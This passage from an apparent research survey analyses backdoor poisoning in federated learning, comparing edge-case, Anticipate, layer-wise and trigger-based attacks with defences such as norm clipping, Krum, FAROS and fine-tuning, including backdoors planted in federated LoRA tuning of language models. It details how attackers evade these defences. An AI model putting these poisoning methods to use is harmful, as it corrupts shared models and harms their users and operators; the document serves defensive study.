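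These figures come from surveys and discussions with experts in 2021, not from measurements of real attacks, and they assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts. The cost of controlling a given share of clients also depends on the size of the deployment. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. In a system with ten million clients, the same share is 1,000 phones, which would cost $25,000.

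The table applies the sampling formula to a system of ten million clients with 1,000 per round and M = 3.

| Share controlled | Clients | Average attackers per round | Largest average movement per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001% | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 3.3% | 330,000 | 33 | 0.1 |

Without a norm bound, even the single compromised phone in the first row is a threat. The server has a 63% chance of selecting it at least once over 10,000 rounds, and one boosted update can be enough to insert the backdoor. Lycklama and colleagues regard this as the main practical reason for a norm bound. They expect an attacker to be selected at least once, but think sustained participation would require more than 1% of clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in the largest systems.

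Under the norm bound, an attacker that controls 0.01% of clients moves the model by at most 0.0003 per round on average. The accumulated displacement can reach the 0.8 needed in the green-car example only if honest training preserves more than 99.96% of it in every round, or more than 99.6% if the attacker controls 0.1% of clients. Honest training is unlikely to preserve that much for a backdoor on common inputs such as ordinary 7s, because honest clients keep training on them with the correct label.

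In small consortia, by contrast, all members usually take part in every round. With M = 3, one malicious member out of ten could move the model by up to 0.3 per round, three times as far as the constant attacker among 30 clients.

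## Why are rare inputs easier to backdoor?

Under a norm bound, an attacker does best with a backdoor that needs only a small change to the model and that honest clients rarely correct. Backdoors on rare inputs tend to meet both conditions because these inputs have little in common with those of the main task. The choice of target inputs also explains much of the disagreement about norm clipping, since this defence works much better against backdoors on common inputs than on rare ones.

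### A linear example

Suppose a model takes two numbers as input and computes the score for the attacker's label by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. All main-task inputs look like (10, 0). The attacker wants to raise the score of one target input by 3 without changing any main-task score, so it must leave the first weight alone and get the whole increase by changing the second.

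A common target might be (9, 4.36), which has length 10 and an overlap of 0.9 with the main-task inputs, where overlap means the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker must raise the second weight by 0.69, since 0.69 × 4.36 is about 3. A rare target might be (1, 9.95), which also has length 10 but an overlap of only 0.1. For this target, the attacker only needs to raise the second weight by 0.30.

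In general, the smallest change that raises the target's score by 3 has the norm

3 / (10 · √(1 − c²))

where c is the overlap and the denominator is the length of the part of the target that main-task inputs do not share.

If the attacker ignored the main task, a change of norm 0.3 would be enough for either target. That change would raise the main-task score by 2.7 for the common target and by 0.3 for the rare one. The common target is therefore harder to backdoor only because the attacker has to protect the main task.

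An attacker that can move the model by 0.1 per round would need about seven rounds for the common target and three for the rare one, if honest training undid none of the attacker's changes between rounds.

Honest training widens this gap. Training a linear model on an input changes the weights in the direction of that input, so training on (10, 0) changes only the first weight and leaves the attacker's change to the second intact. Changing the first weight can still affect the target's score. If honest training lowers that weight by 0.1, the common target's score falls by 0.9 and the rare target's by 0.1. An honest client with a correctly labelled copy of the target would also push the second weight back, and honest clients are more likely to have copies of common inputs.

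A neural network is not linear, so these numbers do not carry over to real models, but experiments show both effects.

### Edge-case backdoors

Wang and colleagues built their attack around rare inputs, which they call edge cases. They define a p-edge-case set as a set of labelled examples in which each input has a probability of at most p, for some small p above zero. The attacker can choose any labels. The definition excludes inputs with a probability of exactly zero because a server can detect those more easily.

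An attacker can estimate how rare an input is by running ordinary inputs through a trained network, fitting a probability distribution to the outputs of the second-to-last layer, and checking how probable the new input's output is under that distribution. By this measure, digits from ARDIS, a collection taken from old Swedish church records, were far less probable than ordinary test digits.

The team tested five tasks.

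| Main task | Clients in total | Edge-case inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 7s from ARDIS | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | One of 1,000 labels, chosen at random |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
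| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word, such as "rude" |

The rare inputs are natural and easy for a person to label, but the original datasets lacked them. CIFAR-10, for example, has no pictures of Southwest planes. The attacker needed few examples. For the planes, the researchers downloaded 245 photographs, used 196 for training and rotated those to make 784.

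In the main test of defences, one attacker took part in every tenth round on CIFAR-10, EMNIST and the tweets. The server clipped updates to a norm of 2 on the image tasks and 1.5 on the tweets. Projected gradient descent planted the backdoor on all three tasks, with and without boosting. Norm clipping slowed ordinary data poisoning but did not stop it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker inserts part of the backdoor in each round it joins.

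Sun and colleagues largely stopped an attacker who took part in every round by using a norm bound of 3. The edge-case attack on EMNIST succeeded under a bound of 2 with a tenth as many attacks. The two federations were the same size, and both attacks made the model read certain 7s as 1s. The networks and training settings differed, so the same bound would not be equally strict in both experiments, but the smaller bound and rarer attacks should both have favoured the defence.

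In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the attack depends on honest clients lacking the target inputs. They gave honest clients none, half or 90% of the edge-case examples, correctly labelled, and gave the attacker the rest. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest clients' share grew, though it was still fairly strong when they held half. The researchers believe honest training on these examples erases the backdoor.

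On the image tasks, this test changes two things at once, because giving honest clients more examples leaves the attacker with fewer. The Reddit version seems to avoid this problem, because the team inserted a favourable version of each Athens sentence 40,000 or 72,000 times across the 80,000 clients without taking any examples from the attacker.

### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues also prove that a network with adversarial examples can be given a backdoor by a limited change to its weights. An adversarial example is an input with a slight alteration that makes the network misclassify it. Their Theorem 1 has three main assumptions:

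- The network is fully connected, uses the ReLU function (which replaces negative values with zero), and has a weight matrix of norm at most 1 in each layer.
- For each target input, an alteration smaller than ε is enough to make the network give the attacker's label.
- At some layer, the activations (the numbers that the layer receives) are linearly independent across all ordinary and target inputs, so no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'.

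Under these assumptions, some change to that one layer makes the network give every target input the attacker's label and leaves its output on every ordinary input exactly as it was. The norm of the change is at most

ε · √k / ρ

where k is the number of target inputs and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations. This value is close to zero when one input's activations are nearly a weighted sum of the others'.

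The proof constructs the new layer to meet two requirements. It must produce the same output as the old layer on ordinary inputs, and it must give each target input the output that the old layer gave the altered version of that input. The later layers are unchanged, so they turn the target input's new output into the attacker's label. The two requirements form a system of linear equations. The third assumption ensures that this system has a solution, and the bound comes from the smallest one.

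As in the linear example, the bound gets worse when a target closely resembles ordinary inputs. The team also derives a lower limit on the change this construction requires. That limit grows as a target's activations approach those of an ordinary input, which the team takes as indirect support for using edge cases.

The theorem shows that backdoored weights exist, but it doesn't cover federated training, where the attacker's training might not find those weights, the change might exceed the norm bound, or honest updates might undo it. The theorem also applies only to a fixed list of target inputs, but an attacker usually wants the backdoor to work on new photographs too.

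The third assumption is also hard to satisfy, because a layer that receives 512 activations can meet it for at most 512 inputs, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The evidence that edge-case attacks work in federated learning therefore comes from the experiments.

Wang and colleagues also prove that checking whether a network ever labels an input differently from a given labelling function is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This does not rule out finding particular backdoors.

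### Larger models have more room

Bagdasaryan and colleagues conjectured that backdoors occupy a network's spare capacity. Wang and colleagues tested this by attacking narrower and wider versions of their CIFAR-10 network. The wider the network, the easier the backdoor was to insert. For the tweets, they varied the size of the network's word representations and hidden layers from 25 to 200. The attack worked easily at 100 and above but became harder at smaller sizes.

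This fits the linear picture, since a model with more parameters usually has more ways to change its output on one input without affecting the others. It also supports the concern that experiments on small digit classifiers understate the risk. An operator could use a smaller model as a defence, but the smaller models were worse at the main task.

### Rare phrases and common answers

In text, the attacker benefits from a rare trigger but not from a rare answer. This shows in the norms of the boosted updates that Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed for variants of the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor. The counts are how many times each word occurs in their Reddit data.

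| Last word of trigger | Count | Target word | Count | Update norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 8,600,000 | palatable | 1,000 | 89.5 |
| is | 8,600,000 | delicious | 11,000 | 53.3 |
| is | 8,600,000 | amazing | 1,100,000 | 37.3 |
| looks | 250,000 | delicious | 11,000 | 45.7 |
| tastes | 11,000 | delicious | 11,000 | 26.7 |

With "delicious" as the target, replacing "is" in the trigger with a word almost 800 times rarer halved the norm. With "is" in the trigger, replacing the target "palatable" with a word about 1,100 times more common cut the norm by more than half. The team had expected both effects from Bayes' rule, because an unusual context provides little evidence to overcome and a common target word already has a high probability.

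Five phrases are a small sample, and they differ in more than rarity. People often write "tastes delicious", so the model probably gave "delicious" a fairly high score after "tastes" before the attack. Some of the advantage may come from this fit rather than from rarity. A test with an equally rare word that has nothing to do with food would separate the two explanations.

Rarity also seemed to affect how long backdoors lasted. Backdoors with a common trigger phrase, such as "like driving", or an infrequent final word, such as "Jeep", faded sooner. Among the image backdoors, the one using striped walls worked better than the one using green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues think this is because green cars are closer to the honest clients' data, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite that backdoor.

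### Common and rare targets under the same bound

Lycklama and colleagues tried to reconcile the conflicting results on norm bounds. In the final version of their paper (2023), they attacked common and rare targets in the same systems. On the digit task, the attacker always wanted 7s read as 1s. The common targets were 310 ordinary 7s from 30 of the system's own writers, and the rare ones were 7s from the ARDIS dataset, most of them in the European style with a bar through the middle. On CIFAR-10, the common target was green cars labelled as birds, and the rare one was Southwest planes labelled as trucks.

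Without a norm bound, one client could plant the common backdoors in a single round by scaling its update by 30 on the digits and 100 on CIFAR-10. On the digits, an L2 bound of 4.0 stopped this attack, and a bound of 1.0 stopped an attacker who took part in every round. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 5.0 stopped both. These bounds hardly reduced main-task accuracy.

The team compared common and rare targets under its bound of 1.5 times the median norm, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10.

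| Attack | Common target | Rare target |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no bound | Works at once, almost gone after a few rounds | Works at once, lasts at least 200 rounds on the digits |
| One round, with bound | Fails | Fails |
| Every round, with bound | Backdoor accuracy stays below 10% | Reaches 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10 |

A rare target therefore helped an attacker that could return round after round, because honest clients did not undo its progress in between, but not an attacker that had only one chance under a norm bound. On this account, the results of Sun and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are compatible, because Sun's team attacked ordinary 7s and Wang's team attacked unusual ones.

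The 500 rounds on CIFAR-10 do not necessarily conflict with the success of Wang and colleagues, whose attacker took part only once every ten rounds, because the two attackers had similar influence over time, though on different networks. Wang and colleagues' server averaged ten clients under a bound of 2, so with equal weights one attack could move the model by up to 0.2, or 0.02 per round on average. In the ETH Zurich system, the server divided the sum of the updates by 100, so an attacker in every round could move the model by 0.02 to 0.03 each time.

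Boosting also mattered less for rare targets, where data poisoning stayed within 50% of model poisoning's backdoor accuracy. Lycklama and colleagues also tried an extreme case in which the attacker assigned a label to images of random noise. Even under the norm bound, the model learned these almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds, and data poisoning did about as well as model poisoning.

One possible explanation for these results is memorisation. Large collections of photographs or text contain many small groups of unusual examples, such as cars seen from odd angles. A model has to memorise these examples to classify them correctly, because there are too few to learn a general rule from. The attacker uses the same ability to make the model learn a false label. On this view, a norm bound tight enough to stop the attacker would also stop honest clients from training the model on their own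 unusual data.

### Rarity is a matter of resemblance

CIFAR-10 contains only 30 pictures of green cars, yet they behaved like a common target, probably because they resemble the thousands of other car pictures that honest clients have. Resemblance to ordinary inputs seems to matter more than the number of copies, as the linear example would suggest.

An attacker can make common inputs less similar to honest data by adding a pattern to them. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to their common targets, backdoor accuracy under the same bound rose by more than 85% on the digits and 25% on CIFAR-10. They explain that the pattern moves the images into a new, rare group. But in an experiment by Naseri and colleagues, a bound of 3 held backdoor accuracy for a one-pixel trigger to 7%, even with an attacker in every round. A single white pixel in the corner changes a digit very little,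 which may be why the trigger's absence from honest data helped the attack less.

In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, norm clipping barely changed the success rate of repeated edge-case attacks. On handwritten characters, the rate was 93.8% with clipping and 91.6% without it; on CIFAR-10, it was 46.8% with clipping and 46.6% without it. Under plain averaging, edge-case attacks succeeded more often than fixed-pattern attacks on handwritten characters but less often on CIFAR-10.

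Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case attacks depend on the dataset but generally last longer than fixed patterns. On handwritten characters, the edge-case backdoor stayed above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack, compared with 48 for the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor did not stay above 50%, while the pattern stayed above it for 263 rounds. The edge-case attack had barely reached 50% on CIFAR-10, so this is a poor measure of how fast it faded.

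Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) suggest in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* that edge-case backdoors can work less well than expected because edge cases still belong to the main task's distribution. A model that generalises well may therefore classify them correctly, for example by recognising a plane in unfamiliar colours from its shape.

Xu and colleagues' own attack uses inputs unrelated to the main task, such as handwritten digits shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attacker replaces part of its training data with these inputs, and replacing 30% is often enough. In its simple form, the attack made malicious models so different from honest ones that two defences, FLAME and Multi-Krum, identified most of them. They then had each malicious client first train an honest model on its clean data, and penalised the backdoored model for differing from it in distance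 or direction. With this change, the success rate against both defences rose to nearly 100%.

Unrelated inputs therefore do not guarantee a small update when the attacker's training is unconstrained. The success of the penalised version suggests that a backdoored model close to an honest one existed, but unconstrained training did not find it.

Common-looking triggers can also work if the attacker controls enough clients. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to photographs of faces, and trained a classifier to get the hair colour wrong whenever the sunglasses appeared. On traffic signs, the trigger was a small blue cap symbol above a stop sign. With about 10% to 20% of the clients malicious and working together, the attack had high success rates under plain averaging and four other rules for combining updates. Many people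 wear sunglasses, so a backdoor trigger doesn't have to be rare, and rarity mainly helps an attacker who controls few clients.

### Do backdoors on rare inputs matter?

Wang and colleagues argue that backdoors on rare inputs matter because the harm falls on particular groups, such as people in certain ethnic dress or people whose handwriting is uncommon in the country that supplied most of the data. They accept that such failures would be infrequent and affect few users.

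Suppose that 1% of users write European-style 7s and that a tenth of all digits are 7s. A backdoor that misreads every such 7 lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which an operator would probably not notice, but the model would misread a tenth of the digits those users write.

Rarity is also no obstacle for an attacker that can produce the trigger itself.

Defences that reject unusual updates can harm the same minorities. Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients, and the honest clients labelled theirs correctly. Krum, which adopts the update closest to its neighbours, never selected an update from any of these eleven clients. Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates, accepted updates from the honest clients with these pictures only when more than one of them took part in the same round.

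In a second test, with 90 clients in every round, one honest client had 588 extra pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum blocked the backdoor but also rejected this client for being too different from the rest, and the shared model did poorly on WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned from both the honest client and the attacker.

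## Does a limit on update size stop an attacker who knows it?

A limit on update size does not reliably stop an attacker who knows it, because the attacker still chooses the update's direction. In 2019, Sun and colleagues told their attacker the exact norm bound, and a bound of 3 still largely stopped the backdoor. Later researchers found better ways to choose the direction, and their attacks often succeed within the bound. Most of these successes come from tests where the attacker takes part frequently and honest clients have no data that contradicts the backdoor.

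### Planning for the honest clients' next updates

Boosted PGD ignores the honest training that follows an attack and may undo the backdoor. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, designed Anticipate to take that training into account. The attacker simulates the next k rounds on its own device:

1. It averages a candidate update with simulated updates from a few honest clients. It cannot see real clients' data, so it trains the simulated clients on random batches of its own clean data.
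2. It simulates k − 1 further rounds in which only honest clients take part.
3. It measures the backdoor loss and the main-task loss in each of the k resulting models and adds them up.
4. It adjusts the candidate update to reduce this total, then repeats the simulation with fresh batches.

The attacker therefore minimises

Σ [L_backdoor(w_i) + L_main(w_i)], summed over i = 1, ..., k

where w_i is the simulated shared model after i rounds. The ordinary attack that Wen and colleagues use for comparison considers only the attacker's own model, then scales the update to the server's limit.

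In the earlier model of accumulation and forgetting, a norm bound caps a, the distance that each attack adds. Anticipate instead raises ρ, the fraction of that distance that honest training preserves each round. Suppose M = 3, each round has ten clients, and the attacker takes part in every fifth round, so a is at most 0.3. With ρ = 0.9, the peaks settle at 0.73, just short of the 0.8 that changes the green car's label, but raising ρ to 0.95 lets them settle at 1.33.

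The team tested the attack with ten clients per round over 2,000 rounds. One attacker took part in 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500, or 50 on Reddit. The table shows backdoor accuracy averaged over the rounds after the last attack.

| Task | Backdoor | Ordinary attack | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | Added pattern, labelled as a ship | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, data divided at random | Added pattern, labelled as a ship | 59.4% | 80.6% |
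| Reddit | "pasta from Astoria is" completed with "delicious" | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Positive tweets about Yorgos Lanthimos labelled negative | 26.9% | 29.9% |

Anticipate made the backdoor last much longer on images but hardly any longer on tweets. Its advantage on images was smaller when the attacker took part in every round of the attack, probably because each update then had to last through less training by honest clients. The attacker could simulate the other clients well enough with only 100 images of its own, but not with random noise in place of images.

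Dilution still limited the attack. With more than 20 clients per round, 100 attacks were no longer enough. On most tasks, the attacker also supplied 2% of all updates during the attack, 200 times the 0.01% of clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues think a model poisoner could control in a large deployment.

Wen and colleagues say their attack, Anticipate, works under a tight norm bound, but they do not state the bound, so the claim is hard to compare with other results. Lycklama and colleagues later ran Anticipate with stated bounds, and a bound of 1 stopped it when the targets were ordinary 7s. The backdoors in the table are all easier for an attacker than targeting ordinary 7s, because each relies on an added pattern, a rare phrase or rare tweets.

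Wen and colleagues designed Anticipate only to defeat norm bounding, and Krum, Multi-Krum and the median all stopped it. These rules also noticeably lowered main-task accuracy, which the team suggests has discouraged companies from adopting them. A trimmed mean preserved more accuracy but only made the backdoor fade sooner. The team concludes that servers should keep the norm bound and add other defences, because the bound still stops model replacement.

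### Scaling the update to the threshold

A simpler attack also succeeded under a norm bound. Fenaux and colleagues trained a backdoored model and scaled the update's norm to exactly the server's threshold. They divided CIFAR-10 at random among 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. The trigger was either a small patch or a pattern blended into the image.

When one malicious client used the patch trigger, the norm bound lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.6% to 90.5% and raised main-task accuracy from 83.0% to 87.9%. With the blended pattern, the success rate was higher under the bound (99.1%) than without it (87.6%). Two malicious clients exceeded 99% with either trigger.

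This result looks very different from the one on EMNIST, although the attacker knew the bound in both studies. Fenaux and colleagues also let their attacker see every honest update before sending its own, but they note that the attack on norm bounding does not need this information. Other differences between the tests are more likely to explain the gap.

| | EMNIST test (2019) | CIFAR-10 test |
|---|---|---|
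| Attackers in every round | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Largest movement per round | M/30 | M/20 |
| Backdoor | Chosen writers' 7s read as 1s | Patch or blended pattern |
| Honest clients' data | Many correctly labelled 7s | No images with the trigger |
| Main task | Digits, with a small five-layer network | Colour photographs, which usually need a larger network |

The choice of backdoor probably matters most. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pattern to common targets, backdoor accuracy under the same bound rose sharply. The extra movement per round also helps the attacker, and a larger network has more room for a backdoor. The thresholds are not comparable between the two networks. Dao and colleagues complain that papers throughout the field differ in the number of attackers, how often they attack and how unevenly the data are divided, yet compare their results as if these differences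 didn't matter.

### Does every usable threshold fail?

Fenaux and colleagues argue that a threshold small enough to stop their attack would greatly reduce main-task accuracy. They tried a range of thresholds, and the attack succeeded at all of them. Smaller thresholds delayed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by up to 20%.

However, they ran this comparison with 8 malicious clients out of 20, which together can move the model by 0.4M per round, compared with 0.05M for one. The result is consistent with that of Lycklama and colleagues, whose norm bound failed on digits when 8 of 30 clients were malicious. It supports the claim for large groups of attackers but not for a single one. In the single-attacker test, main-task accuracy was higher with the norm bound than without a defence, so a tighter threshold might have stopped that attacker without losing too much accuracy. Testing a range of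 thresholds against one attacker would show whether it could.

Other experiments contradict the general claim. On CIFAR-10, Lycklama and colleagues used a bound of 5 to stop an attacker who took part in every round, with little harm to the model, when the target was green cars. In *FAROS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested clipping with a little added noise on 200 clients, 20 of them in each round. On EMNIST, this reduced the success rate of model replacement from 95.7% to 9.2%, and main-task accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

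On EMNIST, the same defence reduced the success rate of projected attacks on rare inputs only from 88.4% to 85.0%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced their success rate from 63.7% to 15.8%, but main-task accuracy fell from 88.2% to 72.1%, which few operators would accept. Whether a usable threshold exists therefore depends on the backdoor, the number of attackers and how much accuracy the operator is willing to lose.

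### Deviations that are too large or too small

Fenaux and colleagues describe the attacker's problem with a quantity called the deviation, δ:

δ = ‖expected average honest update − expected average malicious update‖

The deviation δ differs from the norm of the malicious update. If the honest average is (0.3, 0.4) and the malicious average is (−0.3, −0.4), both have a norm of 0.5, but δ is 1.

Their argument combines two claims. Defences that exclude or limit outliers, such as Krum and norm bounding, work better when δ is large, and above some value δ₁ they stop the backdoor. Fine-tuning, in which the server trains the finished model further on clean data, works better when δ is small, and below some value δ₂ it removes the backdoor. If a server uses both defences, an attacker can succeed only in the gap where

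δ₂ ≤ δ ≤ δ₁

If the defender can make δ₁ smaller than δ₂, the gap disappears. Fenaux and colleagues leave open how wide it is in practice.

The argument applies less well to clipping than to Krum. Krum can discard an update that is far from the others, but clipping only shortens it and keeps its direction. An attacker with a large δ can therefore still contribute an update of norm M.

Some of the paper's own results also go against the argument. The team classes model replacement as a large-deviation attack and Neurotoxin as a small-deviation one. Neurotoxin uses parameters that honest clients rarely change. Fine-tuning alone cut the success rate of model replacement with the patch from 99.8% to 6.3%, but that of Neurotoxin only from 100% to 99.0%. One possible reason is that δ describes a single round, whereas fine-tuning acts on the finished model. Many small updates could have firmly established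 the backdoor by then.

### Combining two defences

The combined defence, Hammer and Anvil, limits outliers during training and fine-tunes the model afterwards. During fine-tuning, the server repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate to remove the backdoor. The server also limits gradient size, because without this limit the model's accuracy collapsed while the backdoor remained.

The table shows the success rate of the patch backdoor after fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images. In the last two columns, the attacker had adapted to the defence used during training.

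| Malicious clients out of 20 | Fine-tuning alone | Norm bounding, then fine-tuning | Krum, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 17.3% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 40.3% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 91.5% | 67.9% | 19.1% |
| 8 | 98.7% | 84.0% | 36.3% |

Krum followed by fine-tuning was the best combination. Krum alone failed because an attacker that knows the honest updates can make its own close to them, and a single malicious client reached a success rate of 96.9%. So although Krum worked against Anticipate, it does not work against an attacker that adapts to it. With a median-based rule, one attacker reached only 5.9%, but two reached 99.8%.

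Fenaux and colleagues count a backdoor as removed when its success rate is below 50%. By this standard, Krum with fine-tuning worked in every test, including those on MNIST and those with unevenly divided data. The standard is lenient, because a backdoor that still works 36.3% of the time could do serious harm.

The combination also lowers accuracy. With one attacker, the final model classified 76.2% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 84.2% for norm bounding and fine-tuning. An operator who expects only one malicious client in 20 might reasonably prefer the norm bound, since the backdoor's success rate was only about six percentage points higher with it.

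Both combinations require clean data on the server. Dao and colleagues object to defences with this requirement because federated learning is meant for data that the server cannot collect. Fenaux and colleagues reply that the server needs only a small set, which it could gather independently of the clients. Such a set may be easy to gather for photographs of traffic signs but harder for private messages or medical records.

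The clean set of 2,000 images was 4% of the training data. With 500 images, Krum and fine-tuning still kept every backdoor's success rate below 50%, but main-task accuracy fell to between 57% and 64%. On MNIST, the server could have reached 94.7% accuracy by training on its clean images alone, and the least accurate defended model reached 97.4%, so the clients' data added fairly little on that task.

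### Smaller changes in the right places

A norm bound limits the total size of an update but not how the change is divided among the network's layers. Suppose honest training changes one layer by 2.9 and another by 0.3. The whole update has a norm of about 2.92, so it passes a bound of 3. An attacker could leave the first layer unchanged and still pass the bound while changing the second by 3, ten times as much as an honest client does.

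This freedom helps an attacker whose backdoor depends on only a few layers. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that small changes to particular layers can compromise the shared model, and calls for defences against attacks that target them. A server could, for example, set a separate norm limit for each layer.

Separate limits for each layer might not be enough either. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, Yang, Yan and colleagues tested an attacker that keeps the change in each layer within the range of ordinary training. They found that malicious updates exceed honest ones by different proportions in different layers, so shrinking the whole update by a single factor weakens some layers more than necessary. The attacker avoids this by limiting each layer separately.

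In the main tests, one of the ten clients in every round was malicious. The attack's average backdoor accuracy stayed above 90% against seven defences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The defences included Multi-Krum, which had limited an ordinary patch attack to 6% or less, and FLAME, which combines clipping with clustering and noise. The attacker took part in every round, so these results do not show how well the method would work for a client that the server rarely selects.

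An attacker can also choose a trigger that requires less change to the model. In *FTA*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a second network to add a faint trigger to each image, with the trigger varying from image to image. The classifier processes an altered image much like one that really has the attacker's label, so it can use features it has already learned. They report success rates above 98% and tested the attack against eight defences. They agree that norm clipping can weaken or even eliminate ordinary backdoors, because the updates for those backdoors are usually longer than honest ones, and they designed their triggers to avoid this.

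### Adaptive scaling as a defence

Scaling can also help the server find malicious updates. But Hu and colleagues point out that an attacker can weaken the backdoor somewhat to make the update look more like honest ones. A detector with fixed sensitivity may then miss a subtle attack or reject honest clients with unusual data.

Their defence, FAROS, adjusts its sensitivity in every round. The server first normalises the updates, then raises the absolute value of each entry to a power φ and restores its sign. This exaggerates differences between entries. With φ = 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the first is nine times the second instead of three times. The server chooses the power for round t with the formula

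φ(t) = 1 + (φ_max − 1) · exp(−κ · D(t))

where D(t) measures how much the updates' directions vary, κ controls how quickly the power falls as they vary more, and φ_max is the largest power allowed. When the updates are very similar, the power is close to φ_max, which makes small differences easier to detect. When they vary widely, it is close to 1, which makes the server less likely to reject honest clients with unusual data.

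The server then finds a core group of similar updates and selects the clients closest to the group's centre. It uses the exaggerated values only for this selection, then averages the selected clients' original updates. A long update in an acceptable direction could therefore still have a large effect, so a norm bound would remain useful.

The main table in the FAROS paper reports that projected attacks on rare inputs had success rates of 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 3.8% on EMNIST, with main-task accuracy of 85.9% and 98.8%. The text gives success rates of 4.7% and 5.8% for the same tests, so it is uncertain how much FAROS improves on Scope, an earlier defence that limited attack success to 5.1% on CIFAR-10. On either set of figures, FAROS did far better than clipping with noise.

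All three attacks in the evaluation are older than FAROS, and none adapts to it. Krum also stopped Anticipate but failed against an attacker who knew how Krum worked, so FAROS needs a similar test.

### Fine-tuning language models

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, tested backdoors in the federated fine-tuning of three language models, LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters. The clients used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. All ten clients took part in each of 20 rounds. Up to four were malicious and multiplied their updates by only 1.2.

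FLAME, the defence that includes clipping, did little to protect LLaMA2. A backdoor that made the model refuse requests had a success rate of 91.0% under plain averaging and 89.3% with FLAME. FLAME raised the success rate of another backdoor, which made the model give negative answers, from 70.7% to 77.0%. On Mistral, FLAME reduced the success rate of one refusal backdoor from 38.6% to 5.5% but raised that of another from 21.1% to 43.7%.

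These results do not isolate the effect of clipping, because FLAME also filters updates and adds noise. The attackers also had little need to boost. If four of ten equally weighted clients aim for the same backdoored model and boost by 1.2, they move the shared model 48% of the way to it, compared with 40% without boosting. If their unboosted updates were the same length as honest ones, a norm bound could remove little more than that difference of 8 percentage points.

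Chen and colleagues instead look for clients whose updates are too similar, because attackers with the same goal tend to push the model in the same direction. This defence reduced the success rate of both LLaMA2 backdoors to 0%. It may be less useful against a lone attacker, because there are no other malicious updates to compare with.

Backdoors can also enter through clients that follow the training procedure honestly. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes Zhao and colleagues' study of federated instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow instructions. Poisoned examples spread across honest clients made up less than 10% of the training data, yet the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time. Defences designed to find malicious clients failed to detect the attack. A norm bound would probably not help much either, because no client boosts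 or manipulates its update.

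## What does a limit on update size cost, and can a server enforce it on updates it cannot see?

A well-chosen norm bound reduces accuracy almost not at all, but one that is too tight slows honest training. Adding enough noise for real privacy reduces accuracy much more. A server can enforce a bound even when secure aggregation hides the updates, if every client proves cryptographically that its update is within the bound. These proofs take a lot of computing resources, so the systems that use them have mostly handled small models.

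### Choosing the bound

A loose bound leaves the attacker room to boost, while a tight one forces honest clients to shorten their updates, so the shared model learns more slowly. Lycklama and colleagues stopped attacks on common targets with bounds of 1 on handwritten digits and 5 on CIFAR-10. Bounds of 0.1 on the digits and 1 on CIFAR-10 slowed training unnecessarily, while a bound of 30 on CIFAR-10 was too loose.

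A tight bound affects some honest clients more than others. Clipping an update of norm 6 to a bound of 3 has the same effect as halving that client's weight in the average, while a client with an update of norm 2 keeps its full weight. Clients with unusual data probably send larger updates, because the shared model fits their data poorly and training changes the model more. Clipping would then reduce the influence of the clients the model serves worst. This harm, like a backdoor on rare inputs, would barely change average accuracy.

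The same bound can be strict for one model and generous for another just because they have different numbers of parameters. If training changes every parameter by 0.001, the update's norm is 0.001 · √d, where d is the number of parameters. That gives 0.14 for a network with 19,000 parameters and 3.2 for one with ten million, so a bound of 3 would clip only the second. A bound can therefore be judged only against the usual norm of honest updates in the same system.

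That usual norm also falls as the model converges. If it drops from 2 to 0.5 while the bound stays at 3, the attacker can boost an update of typical length by a factor of 6 instead of 1.5. A server can avoid this by recalculating the bound each round from a statistic that attackers cannot easily distort. If nine clients report norms of 1 and an attacker reports 1,000, the mean is about 101 and the median is still 1. The median withstands false reports from up to half of the clients.

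Lycklama and colleagues set the bound at 1.5 times the median update size, because a bound at the median would affect half of all updates. Their bound did not slow training. The factor still needs tuning, but it depends less on the model than a fixed bound does.

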